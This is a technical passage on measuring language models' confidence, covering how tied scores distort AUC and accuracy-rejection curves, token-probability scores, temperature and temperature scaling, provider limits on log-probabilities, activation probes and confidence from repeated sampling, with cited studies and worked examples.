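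These bounds exist because medical papers often report only a test's sensitivity and specificity at one threshold. Stein's *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* applies them to Covid-19 diagnosis and credit card fraud. An evaluator who has only a language model's yes/no answers can use them too, and report an AUC "between 0.72 and 0.98". The width of that range is the share of tied pairs, here 26%. This also holds for scores with more than two values, because breaking ties without changing the existing order can raise or lower the AUC by at most half the share of tied pairs.

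All this concerns ranking cases by class. But bare yes/no answers provide no score for ranking a model's right answers above its wrong ones.

### Straight lines and steps on accuracy-rejection curves

Ties can distort other curves much more than they distort an ROC curve. An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accuracy improves as an operator rejects more of the least confident answers, and the area under it is called AUARC. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that the way evaluators join the points on this curve can reverse a comparison between methods.

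Qwen3-32B, an open model, was asked to label the 872 film-review sentences of the SST-2 test set as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its answers had a confidence of 95. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also concentrated its answers on a few values, and neither model's scores spread out much more when it reasoned first. On a scale from 0 to 9, the SST-2 scores took seven different values, and most scores were 8 or 9.

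Tied scores can force an operator to reject more answers than a finer score would. On SST-2, one threshold rejects 205 sentences (23.6%) and leaves an accuracy of 97.9%. The next rejects 345 (39.7%) and leaves 98.7%. The 140 sentences in between have the same confidence, so a threshold must keep or reject all of them, and an operator who wants 98% accuracy has to reject 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues built a finer score from the probabilities of the digits, described in the next section, that reached 98% by rejecting 28.1%.

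To turn these few points into an area, the evaluator has to decide what happens between them. Linear interpolation draws a straight line from each point to the next. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy level until the next threshold actually exists. The researchers computed AUARC both ways for five confidence scores from Qwen3-32B and averaged the results over four datasets covering sentiment, topics and product searches:

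| | Linear (rank) | Stepwise (rank) | Share of answers at the five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 92% |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 93% |
| Average stated confidence of four samples | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 45% |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0% |

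Consistency sampling, in the first row, fell from first place to last. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.703, and it dropped from first to last among the four methods available for that model. Token probability, which rarely produces ties, had the same AUC either way.

Most of the drop probably comes from the right-hand end of the curve, where accuracy is 100% by convention because the operator has rejected every answer. With four samples, the highest possible confidence is four out of four, and many answers reach it. Suppose the samples agree completely on 80% of the cases, and 70% of those answers are right. The last usable threshold then rejects the other 20% of cases and leaves an accuracy of 70%. No threshold can separate the tied answers, but linear interpolation still draws a line from 70% up to 100%. The line's average height is 85%, compared with 70% for the step.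 Over 80% of the horizontal axis, that 15-point difference adds 0.12 to the area, about as much as consistency sampling lost.

In the extreme case, linear interpolation gives a high AUARC to scores that contain no information. Random confidences had an AUARC of 0.652 in the same experiment, so the answers were about 65% accurate overall. If a model gave every answer the same confidence, the curve would be a single line from 65% to 100%, with an area of about 0.83, which is higher than the AUARC of any of the five methods in the table.

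Stepwise interpolation is slightly too strict between two real thresholds, because an operator can reject some of a tied group at random. This raises expected accuracy between the two points, but along a curve that stays below the straight line, so the true area is between the stepwise and linear estimates. But on the last stretch, random rejection leaves expected accuracy flat, as the step does. The collapse of consistency sampling is therefore real, but the order of the methods at 0.731 and 0.734 may be wrong.

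### Why straight lines suit an ROC curve

Muschelli's paper shows that most common statistical programs give ties half credit when they compute AUROC, although Merdjanovska and colleagues cite it as evidence that stepwise interpolation, which gives ties no credit, is already the default. Muschelli ran one yes/no predictor, with a sensitivity of 0.588 and a specificity of 0.619, through the programs. Four R packages, the Python library scikit-learn, SAS and Stata's roctab command all gave 0.604, the half-credit value. Only Stata's rocreg command gave the no-credit value of 0.364, which is sensitivity times specificity. One of the R packages drew a stepped curve by default but still reported 0.604, which may have added to the confusion.

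Scikit-learn's current code is consistent with this survey. In *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*, the AUROC function passes the points of the curve to a general function called auc. The documentation of scikit-learn's *auc* says that this function uses the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines. Merdjanovska and colleagues blame auc for the inflated AUARC figures in earlier papers, since scikit-learn has no special function for accuracy-rejection curves. Their remark is right about precision-recall curves, for which the documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* describes a stepwise sum and warns that linear interpolation can be too optimistic.

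A straight line across tied scores is correct on an ROC curve because both axes measure cases as a fraction of a fixed total. If tied cases cross the threshold in random order, positives and negatives arrive in a constant proportion on average, so the expected path is straight. Accuracy and precision are fractions of a group that changes size as the threshold moves, so their expected paths bend, and a straight line is wrong. An ROC curve also needs no endpoint convention that could inflate the area. It always begins at (0, 0) and ends at (1, 1), so a constant score correctly gets an AUC of 0.5.

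Evaluators can therefore use AUROC to assess consistency sampling fairly without changing the software. In the same experiment with Qwen3-32B, consistency sampling had an AUROC of 0.573, the lowest of the five methods. The others ranged from 0.623 to 0.689.

Muschelli nevertheless prefers steps for predictors that are discrete by nature, because straight lines hide the lack of thresholds. The paper compares the yes/no predictor with a four-level one on the same number of cases. Both have an AUC of 0.604, although the four-level predictor offers three thresholds and the yes/no predictor only one. The criticism is fair, but with steps a useful predictor can get an AUC below 0.5, as the 0.364 shows, and a constant score gets 0. An evaluator could also raise the stepwise AUC in the earlier example from 0.72 to about 0.85 by adding tiny random numbers to the yes/no answers. A better solution is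 to keep the half credit and report the number of distinct scores next to the AUC.

### How many thresholds a score offers

Sun and colleagues measured that number directly. They tested nine models on three sets of yes/no questions: BoolQ (questions about a passage), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research). They excluded two models from BoolQ, which left 25 model-dataset pairs. For each pair, 70% of the cases were available for fitting and the other 267 to 300 for testing.

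They compared seven ways to build a score. The simplest is the stated confidence from one reply, converted to a class probability. Most of the others combine ten replies per case, in which the model answers either ten different sub-questions, such as whether the two sentences share many words, or ten paraphrases of the original question. Each set of ten numbers is either averaged or put into a logistic regression fitted on labelled cases, which makes four scores. The sixth score applies temperature scaling to the sub-question regression. The seventh uses the best three sub-questions and serves only as a diagnostic, because choosing them well is hard in practice.

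To count thresholds, the researchers used the operator's point of view. An operator automates confident answers of both kinds, so a class probability of 0.9 and one of 0.1 are equally acceptable. The relevant quantity is

q = max(s, 1 − s),

where s is the class probability. Each distinct value of q is one acceptance level, and a threshold must treat all cases at the same level alike.

Stated confidence had between 1 and 13 acceptance levels, with a median of 6. In the median pairing, 58% of the test cases shared a single level. An operator who wanted to automate the most confident 30% of cases usually could not have selected them. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to fall at that shared level, 0.58², or about 34%, of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer would be tied there. Breaking those ties with a finer score could move the AUC by up to 0.17 in either direction.

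Sun and colleagues conclude that stated confidence ranks cases well after conversion, despite its coarse levels, because it averages 0.80 on their normalised precision-recall measure. That average is probably too high, for the reason that applies to AUARC. GPT-5-nano gave nearly constant confidence, and its accuracy matches the share of positive cases, so it apparently gave the same answer almost every time. A nearly constant score cannot rank cases, so its area under the precision-recall curve should equal the share of positives, about 0.62 on BoolQ. The study's figure is 0.812, halfway between 0.62 and 1. The figures for the other two datasets, 0.830 and 0.811, are also halfway between the share of positives and 1. Drawing the curve as a straight line from perfect precision at zero recall would produce these values.

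If so, a constant score gets 0.5 on the normalised scale, where 0 was supposed to mean random, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.41 on PubMedQA, did worse than a constant would. The strong models' results can't be inflated as much. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, had an unnormalised area of 0.96 to 0.97 on all three datasets. So stated confidence can rank well for the better models, but the average overstates how well it ranks overall.

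### Attempts to get a finer score

The ten-reply scores had far more levels. With the calibrated sub-question regression, the median rose from 6 levels to 228, close to one for every test case, and the largest tie shrank from 58% of the cases to 3%. The number of levels increased in 22 of the 25 pairings. The other three all involved GPT-5-nano, which stayed at one level.

Ranking improved much less often. On the precision-recall measure, the paraphrase regression beat stated confidence in 9 of the 25 pairings, and the sub-question regression did so in 4. The largest gain was for a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B on MNLI, whose score rose from 0.799 to 0.952 with paraphrases. When the original answers were more than 90% accurate, the score fell by 0.048 on average. It also fell in some less accurate pairings. On PubMedQA, Llama-3.1-8B was right 85% of the time, and paraphrases lowered its score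 from 0.943 to 0.790.

Straight-line interpolation would favour coarse scores over fine ones, so it may explain some of these losses, but not the biggest, which was GPT-4.1-mini's on BoolQ. Its score fell from 0.976 to 0.772 with sub-questions but only to 0.961 with paraphrases, so the sub-questions must have been poor. The regression also learns from labelled cases, which makes it a new classifier as well as a new confidence score, so some of the weak models' gains may come from those labels.

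Averaging the answers to sub-questions is riskier than combining them with a regression. On MNLI, the average had a precision-recall area of 0.462, below the share of positives, while the regression reached 0.912. A "yes" is evidence for the positive class on some sub-questions and against it on others, so averaging cancels the information, whereas a regression can give the two kinds weights with opposite signs.

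Token probabilities require only one call, but they were available for just two of the nine models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini. For these two, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" ranked cases slightly better than stated confidence, by 0.003 to 0.050. Between 65% and 94% of the cases had a q above 0.99. The researchers rounded scores to four decimals, reasoning that no operator would set a finer threshold. This left 24 to 91 distinct levels.

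Temperature scaling then spread out the crowded values. It cannot change their order or break ties, so an operator who could set exact thresholds would gain nothing from it. But the study used a fixed menu of 200 thresholds, about half of them in the range that q can take. Before scaling, the useful differences between scores fell between the last few thresholds. After scaling, the share of cases that GPT-4o-mini could automate on this menu with at most 5% errors rose from 0–5% to 63–75%.

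Asking the model for more digits, to three decimal places, worsened ranking in all six pairings that the researchers tried. For GPT-4o-mini on PubMedQA, the precision-recall area fell from 0.936 to 0.580, slightly below what a random order would get. Sun and colleagues describe the extra digits as noise, but noise in the last digits can't fully explain the drop. If the model had only added random digits to its earlier scores, a case at 0.95 would still have ranked above one at 0.80. The request must also have changed the leading digits or the answers.

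Random digits are of little use to an operator. In a check, adding noise to the stated confidence left the share of cases the operator could automate unchanged in 17 of 18 pairings. More confidence levels are useful only if they carry information about which cases are harder.

The study covers only three English benchmarks, on which 62% to 66% of the cases are positive, so it does not show what happens when positives are rare or when there are more than two classes. Most of the models are small, and the favourable result for token probabilities depends on two of them. The link between weak models and gains from ten replies is exploratory because the pairings share models and datasets. The ten-reply regressions need at least 155 labelled examples and ten times as many calls.

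### Missing, coarse and miscalibrated scores

The nine cases at the start of this section, which have an AUC of 0.825, show that three faults in scores affect AUC differently. People sometimes treat these faults as one when they argue that language models cannot have an AUC because they give no calibrated scores.

Overconfidence that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUC at 0.825. Scores that are too coarse can lower or raise it. If the model gives 0.20 to every case in the bottom two rows, three correctly ordered pairs become ties and the AUC falls to 0.75. If it instead gives the top two rows the same score, one wrongly ordered pair becomes a tie and the AUC rises to 0.85.

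Finally, suppose the reply for the positive case at 0.20 is malformed and the evaluator drops it. The AUC rises to 13 / 15, or 0.87, because the model failed to answer on its hardest positive case. The study of 80 models in the previous section had to drop 17% of its replies on average. If 17% of the positives and 17% of the negatives have no score, only 0.83², or 69%, of the pairs remain. If the AUC on those pairs is 0.80, the AUC on the full set could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.86. The evaluator should report how many cases in each class had no score, or give all of them the same middle score to keep them in the calculation.

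Miscalibration is harmless to AUC only if it distorts every case in the same way. If a model inflates its confidence more on legal questions than on medical ones, a test set that mixes the two will have cases in the wrong order, and applying the same correction to every score will not fix the order.

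## Token probabilities and temperature

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, to many decimal places, but the software normally discards these probabilities. An evaluator who can read them gets a confidence score with hundreds of distinct values. That is enough to break most of the ties that occur when, for example, a model outputs 95% as its confidence for half of its answers. The finer score can still be badly calibrated or rank cases poorly.

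### Three scores from token probabilities

For a yes/no question, the evaluator compares the two answers at the point where the model writes one of them:

s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.06, "No" 0.28 and "no" 0.02, and spreads the other 0.04 over unrelated tokens. Adding up the spellings gives 0.66 for yes and 0.30 for no, so s is 0.66 / 0.96, or about 0.69. As long as "yes" is always in the numerator, s is already the class probability. Some interfaces return only the few most probable tokens. If "No" is missing from the list and the program counts it as zero, s is exactly 1, so all such cases are tied again. The program can instead give the missing token the lowest probability on the list, which is the most it could have.

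Open-ended answers have no fixed pair of tokens to compare, but the evaluator can ask the model whether its own answer is true and apply the same formula to the probabilities of "true" and "false". The score then depends on a single token, regardless of the answer's length or wording. This method requires a second call to the model and is susceptible to the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured.

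The third score uses the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the length-normalised probability is

exp((1/n) · Σ log pᵢ),

which is the geometric mean from the first section. It stops long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, but it can also hide doubt. If a three-token name has probabilities of 0.4, 0.99 and 0.99, the model was unsure only about which name to begin. The product is 0.39 and the geometric mean is 0.73, because two easy tokens dilute the hard one. The geometric means of all possible answers don't add up to 1 either, so there is no particular reason to expect this score to be calibrated.

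### Language models as risk scores

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on a question that has no certain answer. Each model received ten facts about a respondent to a US census survey, such as age and place of birth, and had to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. People who share all ten facts earn different amounts, so even the best possible model would give many intermediate scores. The researchers offered the two outcomes as options A and B, computed P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)), and averaged the scores over both orders of the options, because models tend to favour one position.

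They also asked for the probability directly, as a number. These are some of the results on 160,000 people, where ECE compares the score with the share who earned more than $50,000:

| | AUC, tokens | ECE, tokens | AUC, stated | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
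| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

Both versions of Llama had an AUC of 0.86, although the base model's scores bunched around 0.5 and many of the tuned model's were close to 0 or 1. Gemma gave nearly everyone a high score and so predicted that everyone earned more than $50,000, but only 37% did. Its AUC was still 0.84, because its scores put most of the higher earners above the lower ones. Without any labelled data, the language models ranked people almost as well as a conventional classifier (gradient-boosted decision trees) trained on 1.5 million labelled records, which had an AUC of 0.90. They were much worse calibrated than the classifier, whose ECE rounds to zero.

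The census result was relatively favourable. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) used the same software on 31 datasets from finance, medicine, transport and other fields. The median AUC was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini, 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.82 for GPT-4o, and AUCs on individual tasks ranged from below 0.5 to above 0.9. Success on one question is also weak evidence of success on another, even within the same dataset. When GPT-4o mini predicted different columns of the same datasets, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUC.

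Ren and colleagues disagree with Cruz and colleagues about what is wrong with the calibration. Overconfident scores are too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom. But in many of the 31 datasets, the scores were too high everywhere or too low everywhere, as if the model had ranked people correctly by risk but used the wrong overall rate for the outcome. The two faults need different corrections, as the part on temperature scaling explains.

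### Weighting the digits

Token probabilities can also refine a stated confidence. When a model writes "95", it could have written other digits, and Merdjanovska and colleagues average over them:

score = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d), with d from 0 to 9 in both sums.

Suppose for one case the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7, 8 with 0.2 and 7 with 0.1, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with 0.2. The tens contribute 63 + 16 + 7 = 86 and the units contribute 4, so the weighted score is 90. For another case, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.9 and 8 with 0.1, and the units digit is 5 with 0.9 and 8 with 0.1. The weighted score is 89 + 5.3 = 94.3. The model's most likely output is "95" in both cases, but the weighted scores rank the second case higher.

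The formula treats the two digits as independent, which they aren't, because the model might follow an 8 with different units digits than a 9. The interface returns the units probabilities only for the tens digit that the model wrote, so getting the exact average would take another pass through the network for each possible tens digit. The error is small, though. In the first case, tens digits other than 9 have a total probability of 0.3, and the average units digit after them can't differ from 4 by more than 5, so the score is off by at most 1.5 points. The method also assumes that the model writes each digit as a separate token, and a stated 100 needs a separate rule.

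With Qwen3-32B on the four classification datasets from the previous section, digit weighting raised the stepwise AUARC from 0.713 for plain stated confidence to 0.736. It also raised the number of distinct confidence values from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630. Both methods cost 1.7 times as much as asking for the label alone. Averaging the stated confidence of four samples gave an AUARC of 0.734 but cost 6.8 times as much as the label alone.

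Part of the gain in AUARC comes from the measure, because the stepwise version penalizes tied scores slightly too much. AUROC gives ties half credit, and there digit weighting scored 0.670, only slightly above the 0.661 for plain stated confidence and below the 0.689 for asking for two guesses. Digit weighting lowered ECE only from 0.235 to 0.234. It is therefore an easy way to get more thresholds, but it does little for ranking and almost nothing for calibration.

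### Why the probabilities crowd near 1

In instruction-tuned models, most of these scores are close to 0 or 1. One cause is the training described earlier, in which rewards concentrate probability on the preferred answer. Cruz and colleagues found the same concentration when they gave Mixtral 8x7B only a few of the ten facts, too few for anyone to predict income well. The tuned version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

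Written reasoning has a similar effect, for a different reason. The probability of the final token depends on all the text before it, and by then the reasoning has usually settled the matter. If r stands for one possible chain of reasoning, the model's overall probability of answering "yes" is

P(yes) = Σ P(r) · P(yes | r), summed over all r.

Suppose a model reasons about an X-ray before answering whether it shows a fracture. Its reasoning concludes "yes" in 70% of runs and "no" in the other 30%, and it then writes the matching answer with probability 0.99. Its overall probability of answering "yes" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. An evaluator who reads the token probability from a single reply sees 0.99 for whichever answer that run reached. That number measures how likely the answer is given that run's reasoning, and doesn't include the uncertainty about which conclusion the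 reasoning will reach.

One way around this is to make the model answer before it reasons. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using a model trained to forecast news events. A single pass before any reasoning recovered most of the answers the model later gave, and its confidence too. This probably works because forecasting depends on what the model already knows or has in its prompt. It is unlikely to work for long calculations, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that models could not predict their own answers to arithmetic problems in advance. The other way is to average over several chains of reasoning, which requires sampling.

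Crowding alone does not lower AUC, because 0.9999 still ranks above 0.9990. But differences that small can change with rounding, which on graphics processors depends on how the software groups requests. Kim and Kang had to score one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, one input at a time because its token scores changed with the padding added to shorter texts in a batch. An evaluator should store log-probabilities at full precision and should not rely heavily on a ranking that depends on the fourth decimal place.

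### The same answers after different prompts

The text before an answer affects its probability much more than rounding does. Kim and Kang measured by how much, using five open instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters and four sets of questions, which makes 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Every model first answered under a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The researchers then froze the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on whether the answer was right. Only the text in front of the answer changed when they computed its length-normalised probability:

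| Text before the answer | Mean AUC for correctness |
|---|---|
| The bare question, then "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.568 |
| The bare question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.549 |
| The original prompt, with "Guess:" opening the model's reply | 0.757 |
| *Stated confidence, for comparison* | 0.702 |

The token score hardly separated right answers from wrong ones when it was computed after a bare question. When it was computed after the prompt that had produced the answers, it did better than stated confidence, and its AUC rose in all 20 settings. Rescaling scores cannot change their AUC, so the prompt must have changed the order of the answers as well as the level of the scores. The better of the two signals changed in 13 of the 20 settings, and in 8 of those the 95% intervals ruled out a tie both before and after.

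The token score's average ECE was nearly the same after the bare question (0.309) as after the original prompt (0.308). However, the score was too low in 18 settings after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. The averages were similar because these opposite errors were about the same size. Changing the prompt also changed whether the token score or stated confidence had the better ECE in 8 settings.

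Most of the effect comes from the instruction to give a short guess. Adding that request, with no mention of confidence, was enough to move the token score from behind stated confidence in AUC to slightly ahead. Adding the rest of the original prompt changed the comparison only a little more. This is probably because a chat model usually answers a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer is improbable whether or not it is right. The multiple-choice version of the experiment supports this explanation. Even its shortest prompt asked for a single letter, and the AUC comparison moved by only 0.043 on average, without changing which signal was better.

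The shift also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and was weaker in base models. The shift may explain some of the disagreement between published comparisons of stated confidence and token probabilities, because researchers read the token score after different prompts and some don't report which prompt they used. All the models in the experiment answered short English questions without reasoning first, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in other settings.

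Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for comparing the two signals. The "gap" in the last column is the difference between the two signals' ECE or AUC.

| Item | What to report | What changed in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | Prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer | After the original prompt, answers generated there scored 0.187 higher than answers from another prompt |
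| Scored answer | That the token score and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead lowered the token score by 0.458 |
| Scoring context | Full prompt and chat template, and where the answer starts | Gap moved by 0.287 (ECE) and 0.189 (AUC) |
| Token aggregation | Geometric mean, first token or another rule | Gap moved by up to 0.060 and 0.070 |
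| Correctness rule | Rule for marking answers, and the answer format | Gap moved by up to 0.181 and 0.033 |
| Metrics | A ranking measure as well as ECE | Which signal has the lower ECE depends on accuracy |
| ECE estimator | Type of estimator and bins | Gap moved by at most 0.027 |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the gap | Five of the 13 AUC reversals did not hold up |
| Supplied answer | Source and exact wording, if the model rates an answer it was given | Another correct name for the same thing moved stated confidence by 0.114 |

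The last row comes from a separate test, in which the models stated their confidence in answers that the researchers supplied. The models gave the dataset's reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one, without being told who wrote either. The ownership bias may therefore arise partly because models agree with what they would have written anyway.

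The safest choice for an evaluator is to read the token score after the prompt that produced the answer, and to fit any threshold or correction to scores read the same way. A threshold fitted on a model's own answers will reject too many answers from other sources.

### Temperature while the model writes

People who want steadier confidence scores often set the decoding temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the token with the largest logit. This is useful for a yes/no evaluation because removing the random draw gives nearly the same labels on every run, but it doesn't change the logits. A model that assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and one that assigns it 0.99 both answer "Yes" every time, and an evaluator who sees only the text can't tell them apart.

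When a model chooses between two tokens, decoding at temperature zero amounts to applying a fixed threshold of 0.5 to the class probability. It therefore gives a single operating point, with one true-positive rate and one false-positive rate. Repeating the evaluation gives the same point, and getting the same answer a hundred times doesn't show how likely that answer is to be right. Other temperatures don't fix overconfidence either. Sarfati and colleagues ran their smaller forecasting model on 296 questions at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, and it was overconfident at every one.

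Runs at temperature zero can still differ. If two tokens have almost equal logits, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. Yes/no labels near the threshold are the most likely to flip. According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a developer's blog post, Anthropic says that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs from its Claude models.

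### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, Guo and colleagues' remedy for overconfident image classifiers, also divides the logits by a constant, but the evaluator does this afterwards to correct the probabilities. Fitting the constant T needs labelled cases that will not be part of the test. For each candidate T, the evaluator divides the logits by T, applies the softmax and computes the average log loss,

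L(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(T),

where pᵢ(T) is the adjusted probability of the correct label for case i. The T with the lowest loss is the one to keep, and a simple search over values between, say, 0.2 and 10 will find it. Logits are not required. Raising each label's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same answer.

Suppose a model gives 0.98 to its chosen label in every case of a two-way task and is right 80% of the time. The log-odds of 0.98 are log(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89, and the log-odds of 0.80 are 1.39, so the fitted temperature T is 3.89 / 1.39, or 2.8. With only 100 labelled cases, the measured accuracy could easily have been 76% or 84%, which would have given a T of 3.4 or 2.3. Choosing T requires labels, because the logits look the same whether the model is right 80% or 98% of the time.

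Using the fitted 2.8 as the decoding temperature would be a mistake, because the software would pick the model's preferred answer only 80% of the time. If that answer is right 80% of the time whether or not the software picks it, accuracy would fall to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

With two classes, temperature scaling leaves AUC unchanged, because it keeps the cases in the same order. Sarfati and colleagues state the rule for confidence scores in general, but it can fail when there are three or more classes and the score is the probability of the top class. Take two cases and T = 2:

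| | Original probabilities | Top probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.5098, 0.4900, 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| Case 2 | 0.630, 0.185, 0.185 | 0.48 |

The model's confidence is higher in case 2 before scaling and higher in case 1 afterwards. In case 1, only two labels have substantial probability, so flattening the probabilities leaves the top one near a half. In case 2, the two weaker labels both gain probability and the top one falls towards a third. The chosen labels stay the same, but an operator who rejects the less confident case will now reject case 2 instead of case 1. An evaluator with several classes should recompute the ranking measures after scaling.

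Temperature scaling also can't fix every kind of miscalibration. It never moves a two-way score across 0.5, so the tuned Gemma model would still predict a high income for nearly everybody at any T. When scores are too high throughout, as Ren and colleagues often found, the evaluator needs a second constant that shifts the log-odds up or down. This two-constant version, called Platt scaling, also preserves the AUC if the fitted slope is positive. Neither method can adjust a stated confidence of 100%, because its log-odds are infinite, so evaluators usually replace it with something like 99% first.

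A correction fitted to token scores applies only to the prompt it was fitted on. Kim and Kang found that such a correction did not carry over when the same answers followed a different prompt.

### What providers allow

Most of these methods need access that the strongest commercial models no longer provide. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, doesn't return log-probabilities or accept a custom temperature. The model also can't run without reasoning, so the probabilities of its answer tokens would probably be crowded near 1 even if users could see them. The November entry for its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, doesn't mention log-probabilities or temperature.

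The restriction is older than GPT-6. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although one user got some from GPT-5.1. Another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, records an error for any temperature other than the default of 1. OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, says only that support for parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

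Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Merdjanovska and colleagues list the Claude interface among those that return no token probabilities. Anthropic has been removing control over temperature more gradually. The blog post on Opus 4.7 reports that this model, from April 2026, rejects any temperature but the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting a temperature can cause an error with Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October, while the older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts one. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, always has its reasoning mode on, although the model adapts how much it reasons. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that users of Fable 5.2's predecessor can't write the beginning of the model's reply, so they can't repeat Kim and Kang's method of placing a fixed answer after "Guess:".

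OpenAI now sells a separate service for this kind of work, the Decisions API, which it released in beta on 6 October 2026 and made generally available on 22 October. The API runs on the small model GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) explains that it is meant for questions with a limited set of answers. Users can ask it to choose among options, rate something against a rubric, or estimate the probability that a condition is true, which is the class probability that AUC needs.

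Willison (2026), in *Release*, asked OpenAI's Decisions API whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0. The service may be rounding its output, so evaluators should count the distinct values it returns on their own data before relying on it for fine thresholds. They should also check its calibration. A news item, *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), quotes a manager at the software company Box, which sends cases to human reviewers when the service is less confident. Box's reported test compared speed and accuracy on 30 insurance certificates, which would be far too few to test calibration.

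An evaluator running an open-weight model controls the software and can read every token's probability after any prompt, at any temperature, so nearly all the detailed evidence on token probabilities comes from open models. Most of these models are small, and the results may not transfer to the largest commercial ones.

### Reading internal activations

With open weights, an evaluator can also skip the output and, as Yax and colleagues did, train a probe on the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Training the probe does not change the language model. The simplest probe that Sarfati and colleagues tested averages the activations over all the tokens of the prompt and reasoning, then takes a weighted sum of the average's components, using fitted weights, to estimate whether the answer is correct.

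The researchers trained such probes for an eight-billion-parameter forecasting model and for two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. In all three, the probe had a much lower ECE than the model's stated confidence. Some of that advantage must come from the labels, because each GLM probe was trained on 11,835 forecasts with known outcomes, using cross-entropy, which rewards calibrated probabilities. Fitting a correction to the stated confidence on the same forecasts would probably have improved it too.

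Probes give a nearly continuous score and need no extra replies, but they require a labelled training set and access to the model's weights. Yax and colleagues found that they can also be less reliable on new subjects.

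## Building a score from repeated answers

When a model reasons before it answers, the token probabilities of one reply reflect only that run's reasoning, and many commercial models don't expose them. Sampling consistency avoids both problems. The evaluator samples k replies to the same question, groups them by meaning, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence score. For a class probability, the evaluator uses the share of replies that name the positive class. The temperature has to be above zero so that the replies can differ, but the method also works with models that don't allow a custom temperature, as long as their default setting lets the replies vary.

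### How precisely a few answers measure a share

In the X-ray example from the previous section, the model concluded "yes" in 70% of its runs. An evaluator who draws k replies sees a share that varies around 0.7 with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / k), where p is the true share.

For a true share of p = 0.7 and k = 10 replies, the standard error is 0.145, so a measured share of 0.5 or 0.9 would not be unusual. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 84 replies. Ten replies also allow only 11 values for the class share, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On a yes/no question, the larger group's share can take only six of these values because it can't fall below 0.5.

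The noise affects ranking too. If two cases have true shares of 0.7 and 0.8, ten replies to each will put them in the right order 60% of the time, tie them 18% and reverse them 22%.

The largest group's share is also too high on average when samples are small. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger group averages 62% of the replies in a sample of ten and 69% in a sample of five. The class share does not have this bias, since chance moves it up as often as down.

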